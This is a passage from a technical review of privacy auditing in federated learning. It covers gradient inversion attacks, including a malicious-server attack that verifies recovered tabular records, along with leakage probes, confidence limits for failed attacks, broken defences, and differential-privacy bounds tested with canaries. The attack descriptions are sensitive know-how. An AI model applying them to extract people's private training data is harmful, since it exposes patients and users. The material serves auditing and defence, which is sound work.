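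The same subtraction works with other scores and other baselines, such as the random-noise test for an attack that uses a generator. The baseline should get as many attempts as the attack.

### Recovery that the attacker can verify

All the scores so far require the original data, which a real attacker doesn't have. An attack that recovers 10% of a client's records is much less useful if the attacker can't tell which 10%. This is a particular problem with tabular data, where a wrong row can look as plausible as a right one.

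In one earlier attack on tables, the attacker runs the same search 10 to 30 times and trusts the quarter of the values that vary least. This is a rule of thumb, because all the searches could return the same wrong value. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues describe an attack that instead gives the attacker a mathematical test of whether a record is genuine.

The attack needs a malicious server, which separates the records with thresholds, as in the attack that isolates images by brightness. Without adding a layer, the server gives every neuron in the model's fully connected first layer the same weights but a different bias, and sets the later layers to pass the signal on in a fixed way. After some rescaling, the difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients depends only on the records between their thresholds. The server then has to find out whether there is one such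 record or several.

To test whether a slice contains a single record, the server sends the client a model with new last-layer weights, which changes how strongly each record contributes. Suppose the slice contains only the record (2, 5), with a contribution of 0.3 in one round and 0.2 in the next. The server obtains (0.6, 1.5) and then (0.4, 1.0). The first is exactly 1.5 times the second, as it must be if both come from a single record. If the slice also contains (4, 1), with contributions of 0.1 and then 0.4, the server obtains (1.0, 1.6) and then (2.0, 1.4). These are not multiples of each other, so the slice must contain more than one record, and the server splits it with further thresholds. Once a slice passes the test, the server recovers its record by division.

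The guarantee assumes that no record in a slice is a weighted sum of the others. Under that condition, a mixture has zero probability of passing the test by chance, although rounding errors can still cause occasional mistakes.

The researchers attacked a client with 2,048 records from a census dataset about income. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and verified them all by round 12, with no false records. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even with a setting that a real attacker could not know. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 real records but also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell which were real. On a dataset of house sales with a less favourable setting, the earlier attack never found more than 1,000 real records, and about 420 false ones remained.

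These results apply to clients that don't inspect the model and use all their data in every round. If the client drew a new random batch each round, the server would be comparing slices that held different records. The main results also concern a single gradient per round. Within those limits, the attack refutes the idea that tables are safe because nobody can recognise a correct row.

An honest-but-curious server can sometimes verify the results of its attack too. In peeling, for example, it checks whether any label fits. An auditor should therefore report how many records an attack recovered, how many false ones it produced, and whether the attacker could tell the two apart.

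### Estimating the information in a gradient

A full attack can take hours and may fail only because the search was poor. Several measures try to estimate the risk without one.

Liu and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a batch and its gradient. The estimate was highest at the start of training and fell as they increased the batch size or added noise. Because it is a lower bound, a low value may mean either that the gradient reveals little or that the network computing the estimate has failed. The standard network for such estimates failed in every configuration they tried, so they had to design a new one.

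It is also hard to tell what a given amount of leaked information means for a person. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) illustrates this by showing reconstructions at different levels of leakage. For six handwritten digits, most reconstructions showed the wrong digit at 8 bits, and all six showed the right one at 30 bits. The attack built them by blending similar images from another collection, none of which was close to the original. So at 30 bits the attacker learned which digit someone had written but did not recover the handwriting.

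Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards auditing gradient privacy risks in image reconstruction attacks*, avoid using the client's data. Their auditor attacks public images, and records the image error and the gradient distance as each search proceeds. The auditor then fits a curve for each image:

image error = A · (gradient distance)² + B · (gradient distance)

If A and B are nearly the same for every image, an attacker can predict how good a reconstruction is from how well its gradient matches. For a small network and CIFAR-10 images, A averaged 0.0055 with a standard deviation of 0.003, more than half the average. The relationship was therefore much less consistent than the researchers suggest when they call the variance of 0.000009 extremely small. The networks also had random weights, and public images may not resemble the client's.

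### Measuring how smoothly the gradient changes

Du and colleagues use a score called input-gradient smoothness analysis (IGSA) to explain why early rounds leak more. The auditor takes the client's real input, changes it slightly in several random ways, and measures how much the gradient changes, giving more weight to the layers near the input. The score is 1 divided by the average change, so an average change of 0.2 gives a score of 5. A high score means that the gradient changes smoothly.

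Across nine image classifiers, reconstructions were acceptable in rounds when the score stayed high and tended to fail once it dropped. This supports using the score to follow one model through training. Using it to compare different models is riskier, because multiplying a model's loss by 10 multiplies its gradients by 10 and divides the score by 10, but doesn't change how well an attack based on cosine distance works.

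The score also describes only the area immediately around the real input. An attacker's search starts from noise, far from that input, and may never reach that area.

### Testing the path from noise to the original

Valadi and colleagues designed a probe that covers this whole distance. The auditor starts with random noise and moves towards the client's real image in a straight line:

x(α) = (1 − α) · noise + α · original

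The image is pure noise at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. At regular points between the two, the auditor measures how much a small step towards the original reduces the difference between the gradients. The auditor then tries ten random steps of the same length from the same point. If one of them reduces the difference more, an attacker trying to minimise the difference would have more reason to take that step than the one towards the original.

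ν is the share of tests in which at least one random step beats the step towards the original, averaged over ten noise images and most of the path. It is 0 if the step towards the original is always the best. If that step were no better than a random one, it would be the best of the 11 steps in about 1 of every 11 tests, and ν would be about 0.91.

The researchers ran the probe on three object detectors, of which only YOLOv8-nano in inference mode had leaked anything visible in a full attack:

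| Detector | ν in training mode | ν in inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In training mode, all three are close to 0.91, so the gradient gave the attacker essentially no guidance. RetinaNet and DETR both resisted the full attacks in inference mode, but the probe showed a difference between them. For RetinaNet, the step towards the original won consistently over roughly the last third of the path, so an attacker who began with a good guess might succeed against it.

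A model with a low ν can leak or resist. With images of 32 by 32 pixels, Swin-T (ν = 0.00) and SwinV2-T (0.05) leaked, while ConvNeXt-T (0.01) and ViT-B/16 (0.09) resisted. A high ν has been more informative, since no model with one leaked in these tests. But it doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a search doesn't have to follow a straight line, and an analytic attack doesn't search at all.

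With photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the probe could not distinguish between models, because ν was 0 for all of them, including those that resisted the full attack. The random steps are smooth patterns whose detail increases with the image's resolution, so at this size they have 49 times as many independent values as at 32 by 32. A random pattern with that many values almost never points in a useful direction, so the step towards the original does better even for models that resist the attack. The researchers suggest using random patterns whose detail doesn't increase with resolution, or comparing with the direction that the attacker's own search would take.

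The probe takes about a tenth of the computation of a single attack run, so an auditor can use it to decide which set-ups deserve a full attack. It should use double-precision arithmetic because the gradient difference can change very little along the path. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, it changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰. In single precision, the full attack produced a uniform image, which would have made the model look safe.

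### What to report

An audit report should give the spread of the scores and show the worst cases, as well as the mean. For example, nine scans at 8 dB and one at 35 dB average only 10.7 dB. The report should also give the number of targets, explain how the auditor chose them, and include confidence limits on any success rate. Tests on targets picked for their vulnerability, such as those by Valadi and colleagues, do not measure how common leaks are.

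When an attack runs several times, the auditor should base the main score on the reconstruction with the best gradient match, because a real attacker would keep that one. The auditor can also report the reconstruction closest to the original, labeled separately, to show the best result the attack could produce.

Thresholds for success don't carry over from one kind of image to another. Swin-T's reconstruction of a photograph showed rough shapes at an SSIM of 0.387, while chest X-rays were unrecognisable at about 0.5. Before attacking the client's data, the auditor can attack similar public images and ask people who know the material, such as radiologists, at what score they begin to recognise a patient or a condition. The auditor should set the threshold then and write it down, because anyone who sets it after seeing the results can make the same reconstructions count as a leak or as a failed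 attack.

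## What follows when an attack fails, or succeeds?

If an auditor recovers a patient's record from a hospital's update, and could not have guessed it without the gradient, the set-up leaks, however many later attacks fail. A failed attack shows only that the attacks the auditor tried did not recover those particular records. Another attack, record or training round might give a different result.

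Assumptions that favour the attacker make a successful attack weaker evidence of real risk and a failed attack stronger evidence against it. Suppose the auditor gives the attacker the true labels of a batch, which a real server might not have. If the attack succeeds, a real attacker might still fail without the labels, but if it fails even with them, a real attacker using the same method would probably fail too. Huang and colleagues therefore give their attacker the labels and the exact batch statistics when they test defences, although they had shown that both assumptions exaggerate the risk.

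Valadi and colleagues tuned their attack by keeping the settings whose reconstructions came closest to the original image, which a real attacker could not do. This makes the attack's failures more convincing, but it may slightly exaggerate how serious Swin-T's partial leak would be in practice.

### What 30 failures show

Suppose an auditor picks 30 of a client's records at random, attacks each one separately and recovers none. If the attack works on a share p of all the client's records, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the solution of

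(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 9.5%. If the true rate were any higher, 30 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, the result is compatible with an attack that recovers 950 of them.

Lowering this limit to 1% requires the attack to fail on all of 299 targets, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995 failures with no success. Valadi and colleagues estimate that a fully tuned attack takes about 100,000 search iterations, so attacking 299 targets would take about 30 million.

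The calculation assumes that the 30 results are independent. If the records came from three batches of ten, and each batch leaked either completely or not at all, the auditor would have only three independent results. Three failures are consistent with a rate of up to 63%, and a single failure on a random target is consistent with a rate of up to 95%.

A random sample can also miss the people most at risk. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a rare disease, a random sample of 30 patients has a 54% chance of including none of them. The limit applies to only one update per record, but a client may send many. If an attack had a 1% chance of recovering a record from each update, and the rounds were independent, it would have a 39% chance of recovering the record at least once in 50 rounds.

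One success in 30 proves that the set-up leaks but gives only a rough idea of how often. The 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.2% to 14.9%.

Each of these limits applies only to one attack on one population of records. For example, gradient matching could fail on 3,000 records, and simple division might still recover all of them.

### How a leaky set-up can pass

A failed attack can give false reassurance if it was poorly tuned. Valadi and colleagues varied the weight on the smoothness penalty by a factor of 100,000 and the size of the search steps by a factor of a million. They used Optuna, a program that chooses each new combination of settings based on earlier results. An auditor who copies the settings from an attack on a different network has tested only one combination in this range.

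Valadi and colleagues argue that a real leak is easy to notice, because recognisable shapes appeared on Swin-T within the first few iterations and in repeated runs. But Swin-T leaked more than any other network in that test, and a weaker leak might be harder to find.

Fan and colleagues examined why an older attack produced only noisy pictures. Neither restarting it many times nor temporarily raising its step size helped. The 30 restarts that Valadi and colleagues gave each network therefore rule out an unlucky starting point, but not a weakness in the search method.

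An attack may also fail because the attacker knows too little about the data. To test how much such knowledge could help, Valadi and colleagues started some searches from noisy copies of the original image. For MaxViT-T and small images, the final LPIPS rose from 0.014 with the best starting image to 0.131 with pure noise. They take this as a sign that the gradient lacks the missing detail, but say the experiment doesn't establish it. A poor search could produce the same pattern, because it would also end near its starting point.

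Du and colleagues defend the use of average scores, but their figures show that averages can hide individual leaks. They counted a small photograph as exposed if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS below 0.1. In batches of 20, a search over pixels exposed only 4% of the images, but it exposed the most vulnerable image in 47.5% of trials. In batches of 100, an attack with a generator had an average LPIPS of 0.132, a failure by their standard, but still exposed 0.1% of the images, or about one for every ten batches. That could be a serious leak for a hospital that sends hundreds of updates.

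Rounding can also make an attack fail, as it did when Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano in single precision. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, and the closest one below 1 is about 0.00000006 smaller. The cosine similarity between the guessed and true gradients was always much closer to 1 than that, so the software rounded it to exactly 1 and the search had no direction to follow. The same attack worked in double precision, which stores about 16 digits.

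An auditor can catch this problem by recording the value of the attack's objective during the search. If the value never changes, the attack's failure is not evidence that the gradient is safe. The auditor should use double precision for the attack's own calculations but start from the update exactly as the client sends it.

### How a test can exaggerate the risk

Known labels make little difference when a client sends the gradient of one example, but they matter more in a batch with repeated classes.

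Attacking a single image is realistic for a clinic that trains on one patient's scan, but not for a hospital that uses batches of 64. A small increase in batch size can change the result. Swin-T's leak disappeared when Valadi and colleagues added a second image.

An untrained model is a fair target if the clients train from scratch, since the first round then uses one, but a poor target if they start from pre-trained weights. Du and colleagues also point out that some well-known attacks used unusual weights. Some researchers drew the starting weights from a much wider range than normal, and others used a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2, a method that learns from unlabelled images. GradInversion did better on such a network than on a ResNet-50 with standard weights.

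After an attack succeeds, the auditor should remove the attacker's advantages one at a time. If an attack recovers eight images from an untrained model with known labels, the auditor can repeat it with estimated labels, then with the project's real starting weights, and then with its real batch size. The first change that makes the attack fail shows which condition was protecting the data. The easy version is still useful because it proves that the attack code works.

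A successful attack under realistic conditions can matter legally even if success is rare. Under the EDPB's test for anonymity, an organisation cannot dismiss the exposure of one patient by citing a low average rate.

### Defences that passed their first tests

When Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching in 2019, they also suggested defending against it by setting the smallest gradient entries to zero. Their attack stopped producing recognisable images once clients removed more than 70% of the entries. Huang and colleagues warned in 2021 that this threshold came from tests with weaker attacks and might not protect against newer ones.

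Quantisation, which rounds each gradient entry to one of a few values, has a similar history. *A Privacy Preserving System for Movie Recommendations Using Federated Learning* (2023) describes a system that compresses updates to fewer than 16 bits per number, and often fewer than 8. It cites an experiment by Ovi and colleagues in which an attack on quantised gradients recovered nothing after 450 iterations, and argues that coarser rounding should hide even more. In work by Valadi and colleagues, a single attack run takes about 10,000 iterations. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the work per iteration differs between attacks, but an attack's failure after 450 iterations is weak evidence that a defence works.

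The movie system's designers also acknowledge a challenge to this reasoning. In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) built a stronger attack and used it on gradients that clients had quantised or cut down to their largest entries. They concluded that neither technique could be relied on to prevent leakage. Du and colleagues class this attack as one that uses learned knowledge of the client's kind of data.

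In *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) similarly show that a damaged gradient can still guide an attacker to an image similar to the original. Their attack searches the images a generative model can produce, and the model fills in detail that noise, clipping or compression has removed from the gradient. An auditor who uses such an attack still needs the random-noise baseline.

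Dropout seemed to protect data because the server doesn't know which neurons the client has switched off. An attacker who ignores this compares gradients from two different networks. In *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) adapted the attack to search for the switched-off neurons along with the images, which works reliably for very small batches.

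The same three researchers had proposed their own defence, PRECODE, which adds a random component to the model to obscure its internal features. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists PRECODE, Soteria and ATS as defences that later work found to be unreliable in some cases.

InstaHide disguises the images themselves by blending each one with a few others and flipping the signs of random pixel values. The client then trains on the results, which look like noise. Carlini and colleagues broke this disguise in 2020. They trained a network to recognise which disguised images contained the same original, grouped those images, and solved for the originals. But Huang and colleagues point out that the attackers already had the disguised images. A federated server has only gradients, so it would first have to reconstruct the disguised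 images from those.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences against membership inference and found that earlier tests had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. Those tests had used weak attacks and had not measured the risk to the most vulnerable records.

In several of these cases, the defence resisted an attack that ignored it but failed against one designed to defeat it. New defences need to be tested against attacks designed for them from the start. For example, *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents HyperFL++, in which each client generates most of its model from a shared network and a private list of numbers. The client sends only the shared network's parameters and keeps the list and the last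 layers private. The paper reports strong protection in theory and experiments.

A simplified version suggests how an attacker might adapt. Suppose the client's weights are

θ = v₁·H₁ + v₂·H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are shared and v₁ and v₂ are private. By the chain rule, the gradient for H₁ is v₁ times the gradient for θ, and the gradient for H₂ is v₂ times the gradient for θ. After one step, the server therefore learns the direction of the gradient that the client wanted to hide, apart from its sign, and the ratio of v₁ to v₂. It would still have to guess the client's private last layers, so this alone doesn't break the defence. But an auditor should test HyperFL++ with an attack that uses this information.

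### Does two-bit quantisation work?

Du and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about quantisation than Yue and colleagues did. They simulated 100 clients that trained a ResNet-18 or a Swin transformer on small photographs. The client under attack had ten images and took one training step, which favours the attacker. The server ran three attacks, including the one by Yue and colleagues.

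QSGD, the main method tested, rounds each entry of a client's update up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. If the allowed values are 0 and 1, an entry of 0.3 becomes 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. The errors largely cancel when the server averages many clients' updates, so training still works, but each individual update is badly distorted. For a ResNet-18 that sorts images into 100 classes, two-bit quantisation stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

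These are the LPIPS scores of the attack by Yue and colleagues against each defence, at the setting that Du and colleagues considered the best compromise between privacy and accuracy:

| Model and dataset | Quantisation | Largest entries only | Clipping | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
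| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.190 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.186 |

By Du and colleagues' cut-off of 0.1, quantisation and added noise stopped the attack every time. Sending only the largest gradient entries failed to stop it once, and clipping failed twice. But quantisation's score of 0.117 is close to the cut-off, and Fan and colleagues found some recognisable pictures among reconstructions with much worse average scores. Du and colleagues also allow a practical defence to reduce accuracy by up to 30%, which few hospitals would tolerate.

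They attribute the conflict to Yue and colleagues not testing the defences thoroughly in a practical federated setting. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that reproduces the earlier success and then changes one condition at a time. Their results are good evidence that quantisation stops these three attacks in these set-ups. A future attack might do better, for example by combining a small client's updates from many rounds to average out some of the rounding errors.

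### How large is the practical risk?

Researchers disagree about whether gradient leakage is a serious danger in real projects. Du and colleagues call the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Guo and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison of attacks, found that practical conditions severely limit them. Valadi and colleagues consider image reconstruction improbable in modern, well-optimised systems. By contrast, Fan and colleagues conclude that federated learning still carries significant risks, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi conclude that researchers have underestimated the leakage.

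Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested:

| Researchers | Attack | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Existing gradient-matching attacks, some with a generator | ResNet-18 and other image classifiers; up to ten local steps |
| Valadi and colleagues | Gradient matching without a generator | Full-size classifiers and object detectors; mostly one image and one step |
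| Fan and colleagues | Gradient matching with a better search | Small image classifier; batches of 16 to 64; up to 12 local steps |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Peeling | Two-layer network with random weights; one step on a large batch |

The results of Valadi and colleagues are compatible with those of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi. Peeling needs a fully connected first layer, which the full-size image classifiers lack. A vision transformer can resist gradient matching even though an attacker can recover every record in a batch from a simple network for tabular data. The claim that leakage has been underestimated is well supported for networks like the tabular one, but the peeling experiments are not evidence about the vision transformer.

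Fan and colleagues blame the failures of gradient matching on the search, while Valadi and colleagues think that the gradients of large modern networks often lack the information needed to reconstruct the data. Valadi and colleagues also say that most progress has come from giving the attacker extra help. But Fan and colleagues improved the search without a generator or the client's batch statistics, and peeling needs no extra help either. Fan and colleagues have good evidence that poor searches explain some earlier failures on small classifiers. We don't yet know whether the same is true of a network such as ViT-B/16, and running the improved search on the networks that Valadi and colleagues tested would help settle this.

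The researchers also disagree about how many local steps a realistic client takes. An organisation can look up its own settings, so it doesn't have to resolve that disagreement.

The evidence suggests that gradient matching poses little risk to a large modern image classifier trained with big batches and many local steps. It also suggests a significant risk to small convolutional networks trained with a low learning rate, and to any model with a wide, fully connected first layer.

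Overestimating the risk of leakage can do harm, as can underestimating it. Valadi and colleagues write that the Swedish heart-failure project did not continue after IMY's conclusion, despite its promise for patients. They use the case to argue for better risk assessments, but their experiments cover only images, and the hospitals' records were tables. Attacks on fully connected layers are more relevant to models trained on tables, and the one in *SPEAR++* has recovered data even after many local steps.

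### Limits that cover only some attacks

A mathematical limit on one attack method can be mistaken for a limit on leakage. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi discuss an earlier theorem about attacks that recover a record only when some neuron responds to that record alone. A neuron in the first layer divides the possible inputs with a flat boundary, so it can isolate a record only if that record is at an outer corner of the batch. Such an attack can therefore recover at most as many records as the batch has corners.

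In the earlier example of patients aged 35, 38, 41 and 87, the corners are the youngest and the oldest, so the limit is two patients. Peeling can recover all four, because each subtraction leaves a new youngest or oldest patient.

The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to attacks that subtract records or to *SPEAR*, which needs no isolated records. A malicious server used similar data to adjust the first layer's biases and recovered every record from a table of phone sensor readings, in batches of up to 512. This happened even though the theorem had seemed to offer the most protection to tables with few columns, because such data have few corners.

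Gu and colleagues offer a different kind of limit for selective encryption, in which clients encrypt only the most important gradient entries. Encrypting everything can increase communication costs by a factor of 10 to 100. They derive a minimum for the attacker's error:

error ≥ (distance between the two gradients) / C

The two gradients are those of the reconstruction and the original, and C is a constant that depends on the model. Gu and colleagues present this as a limit on any gradient inversion attack, but they assume that the reconstruction's gradient is wrong in the encrypted entries. If the unencrypted entries are enough to find the original, the reconstruction has the right gradient everywhere, so the distance between the two gradients is zero and so is the minimum error.

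This can happen even with two neurons. Suppose the client's record is (2, 5), and the values of c are 0.3 and 0.1. The first neuron's weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and its bias gradient is 0.3, while the second neuron's are (0.2, 0.5) and 0.1. If the client encrypts the two largest of these six numbers, 1.5 and 0.6, the second neuron's gradients remain readable, and dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gives (2, 5) exactly. Gu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this weakness. They found that encrypting the largest entries generally worked well against gradient matching, but no way of choosing the entries was best against every attack.

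## What can a proof of privacy establish, and how is the proof tested?

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn from an update or a model, including attacks not yet invented. It caps the influence of each person's data and adds random noise to hide what remains. A proof gives the size of the limit, but it covers only the algorithm it describes, and the running code may differ. Auditors therefore attack the system to see whether it leaks more than the proof allows, which can refute the claimed limit but can't confirm it.

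### The definition

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ E) + δ

E might contain all the outputs that lead an attack to report that Anna's record was in the data. Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0, and the attack wrongly reports her record 10% of the time when it is absent. When her record is present, the attack can report it at most e × 10%, or about 27%, of the time.

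A smaller ε gives more privacy, and if ε and δ were both zero, the output would reveal nothing about Anna's record. δ has to be tiny, because an algorithm that published the whole dataset with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. A common choice for δ is 0.00001.

A server can't weaken the guarantee by doing further calculations on a protected update, but each new release does weaken it. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so a client that takes part in 50 rounds with ε = 0.1 each has a total ε of at most 5.

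### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, explain that it needs randomly chosen batches, clipping and noise. The algorithm computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, shortens any that is longer than a limit C, adds them up, and adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum:

noisy gradient = (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σ·C·z) / B

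B is the batch size, z is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the amount of noise. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) is unchanged. Adding or removing one record then moves the sum by a distance of at most 1, however unusual the record is. With σ = 1, the noise in each entry is typically about 1 in size.

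Clipping alone guarantees nothing. A clipped gradient still points in its original direction, which is all that an attack based on cosine distance uses.

### Who is protected from whom

The same amount of noise can protect clients from the server or leave them fully exposed to it, depending on who adds it.

| Who adds the noise | What the server sees | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| The server, after averaging | Every client's exact update | Other clients and later users of the model, but not the server |
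| The server, after secure aggregation | The exact sum of the updates | The same |
| Each client adds a small share, with secure aggregation | The noisy sum | The server too, if enough clients add their share |
| Each client adds the full amount | Noisy individual updates | Everyone outside the client |

Noise that the server adds after receiving the raw updates does not protect against gradient inversion by that server. In the Swedish heart-failure pilot, such noise could have limited what each care provider learned about the other's patients, but the server would still have received both providers' weights.

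Protection from the server requires more noise when each client has to hide its own update. If 100 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 10. With secure aggregation, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of just 0.1, and the sum has the required 1. This smaller amount is enough only if the clients keep their noise secret from the server. If half of them reveal it, the server can subtract their shares, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 0.71.

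### One record or one client

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but a phone may hold hundreds of records about its owner. For δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. An ε of 0.1 for one text message is therefore an ε of 5 for 50 messages, which is weak protection for a fact that all 50 reveal.

To protect the client who owns the data, the proof has to compare datasets that differ in everything one client holds. The system therefore clips each client's whole update instead of each example's gradient, and adds enough noise to hide that update.

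When the clients are hospitals, protecting a whole client is stricter than most patients need, and it requires a lot of noise if there are only a few clients. With two hospitals, the noise would have to hide half of all the data. A hospital can instead run DP-SGD on its own equipment, which protects each record even from the server. If some patients have several scans, it should clip each patient's combined contribution.

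An audit report should state what data the privacy guarantee protects as well as the value of ε, because "ε = 2" could apply to one message or to everything on a phone.

### How well can an attacker detect a record?

Membership inference has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of present records it detects, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of absent records it wrongly reports. Applying the definition to the outputs that make the attack report a record gives

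TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying it to the outputs that make the attack report nothing gives another limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − δ − FPR) / e^ε

These are the highest detection rates that the two limits together allow at a false positive rate of 1%, ignoring δ:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

An attacker does little better than chance when ε = 1. The guarantee rules out almost no attacks when ε = 8, although the system may still resist them in practice.

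A single pair of ε and δ can also make a system look much less private than it is. For one noisy sum with σ = 1, ε is about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. With false alarms held at 1%, that pair alone would allow a detection rate of about 80%, but the real maximum is 9.2%. Along the direction in which the record moves the sum, the attacker sees a value from one of two bell curves, whose centres are one standard deviation apart. To keep false alarms at 1%, the attacker can report that the record is present only when the value is at least 2.33 standard deviations above the lower centre. That is 1.33 standard deviations above the higher centre, and only 9.2% of values from the higher curve are that large.

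Researchers call the distance between the two centres μ. It grows with the square root of the number of equally noisy releases, so four releases with μ = 1 each give a total μ of 2. An auditor who knows μ, or the noise level and the number of rounds, can calculate the whole curve of detection rates instead of relying on one ε.

### How well can an attacker reconstruct a record?

Suppose the attacker knows every record except one. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess would be right without seeing any output. For any possible value v of the missing record, the definition with δ = 0 gives

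P(attack guesses v, if v was in the data) ≤ e^ε · P(attack guesses v, if the record was absent)

Averaging both sides over the record's possible values, weighted by their probabilities, turns the left side into the attack's success rate. On the right side, the output contains nothing about the record, so the guess is correct with probability at most κ. The success rate is therefore at most e^ε·κ.

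*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves that the same limit holds for approximate reconstructions, where κ is the chance that a blind guess is close enough. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) also stresses this baseline.

If a record has 1,000 equally likely values, an ε of 1 raises the attacker's chance of guessing the value from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. With ε = 8, the same formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no useful limit. An older result gives a sharper limit for N equally likely values, e^ε/(N + e^ε − 1), if the guarantee covers changing a record's value as well as removing the record. This limit is 75% for 1,000 values and ε = 8, and 73% for a yes-or-no diagnosis and ε = 1.

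Photographs are much harder to guess. If the chance κ of a close enough blind guess is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even ε = 50 keeps the attacker's chance of reconstruction below 10⁻⁷⁸. A guarantee too weak to hide whether someone's photograph was in the data can therefore still prevent its reconstruction. The protection depends on what the attacker already knows, because κ is far higher for someone who has another picture from the same session.

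When δ is above zero, the derivation adds it to the limit, which becomes e^ε·κ + δ. The limit can then never fall below δ, or 1 in 100,000 for the usual choice. For Gaussian noise, the 2022 study gives a version without this floor:

success rate ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

The formula holds when ρ is smaller than ln(1/κ). For one noisy sum, ρ is 1/(2σ²), and its values add up over rounds. With σ = 1 and κ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the attacker's chance is at most about 10⁻⁹¹ after one release and 3 × 10⁻²⁹ after 100. By then μ is 10, and an attacker could detect the record's presence almost every time.

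The study also tested reconstruction on models trained to read handwritten digits. The attacker knew all the other training images and the starting weights, and had trained thousands of similar models to learn how one image changes the final weights. Without differential privacy, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0089, against 0.0232 for the most similar picture the attacker already had. Differential privacy stopped the attack even at a large ε, with a negligible loss of model accuracy. At stricter settings, the attack still produced realistic but wrong digits.

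The attack targeted a finished model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about gradients. The attack also failed when the attacker didn't know the starting weights, but a server in federated learning knows them.

### The cost in accuracy

The noise has to cover every parameter, which makes large models harder to protect. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with σ = 1 the noise vector has a length of about √11,000,000 × C, or 3,300C. The sum of 64 clipped gradients has a length of at most 64C, even if they all point the same way, so the noise is at least 50 times as long as the sum. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels, while the useful part of the gradient persists.

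Using more examples per step helps because the signal grows and the noise does not. With 10,000 examples in the sum, the signal could be three times as long as the noise. A federation of thousands of phones can therefore have much stronger privacy guarantees than a few small clinics and still train a useful model. Clipping may also reduce what the model learns about rare diseases, because unusual records often have large gradients and so lose the most influence.

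Cebere and colleagues write that few large training projects use differential privacy, partly because of steep losses of accuracy and the cost of rebuilding existing data systems. The digit experiment lost almost no accuracy because the task was easy and ε was large.

### Testing a claimed ε with canaries

To test a claim, an auditor makes a canary, a special record whose presence should be easy to detect. The auditor trains the model many times with the canary and many times without it, and runs a membership attack on each result. Rearranging the first limit on detection gives

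ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack detects the canary in 300 of 1,000 runs with it, and wrongly reports it in 10 of 1,000 runs without it, the formula gives ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.4. Some of that could be luck, so the auditor replaces the measured rates with confidence limits. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice, the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates exact limits for repeated independent trials. With 95% confidence for each, the true detection rate is at least 27.6% and the false positive rate is at most 1.7%, so ε is at least about 2.8. This refutes a claim of ε = 2 but not one of ε = 3.

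The auditor should also rearrange the other limit, which gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and report the larger of the two values for ε. The auditor has to choose the attack's threshold using separate runs, because choosing it on the same results would exaggerate the attack's success.

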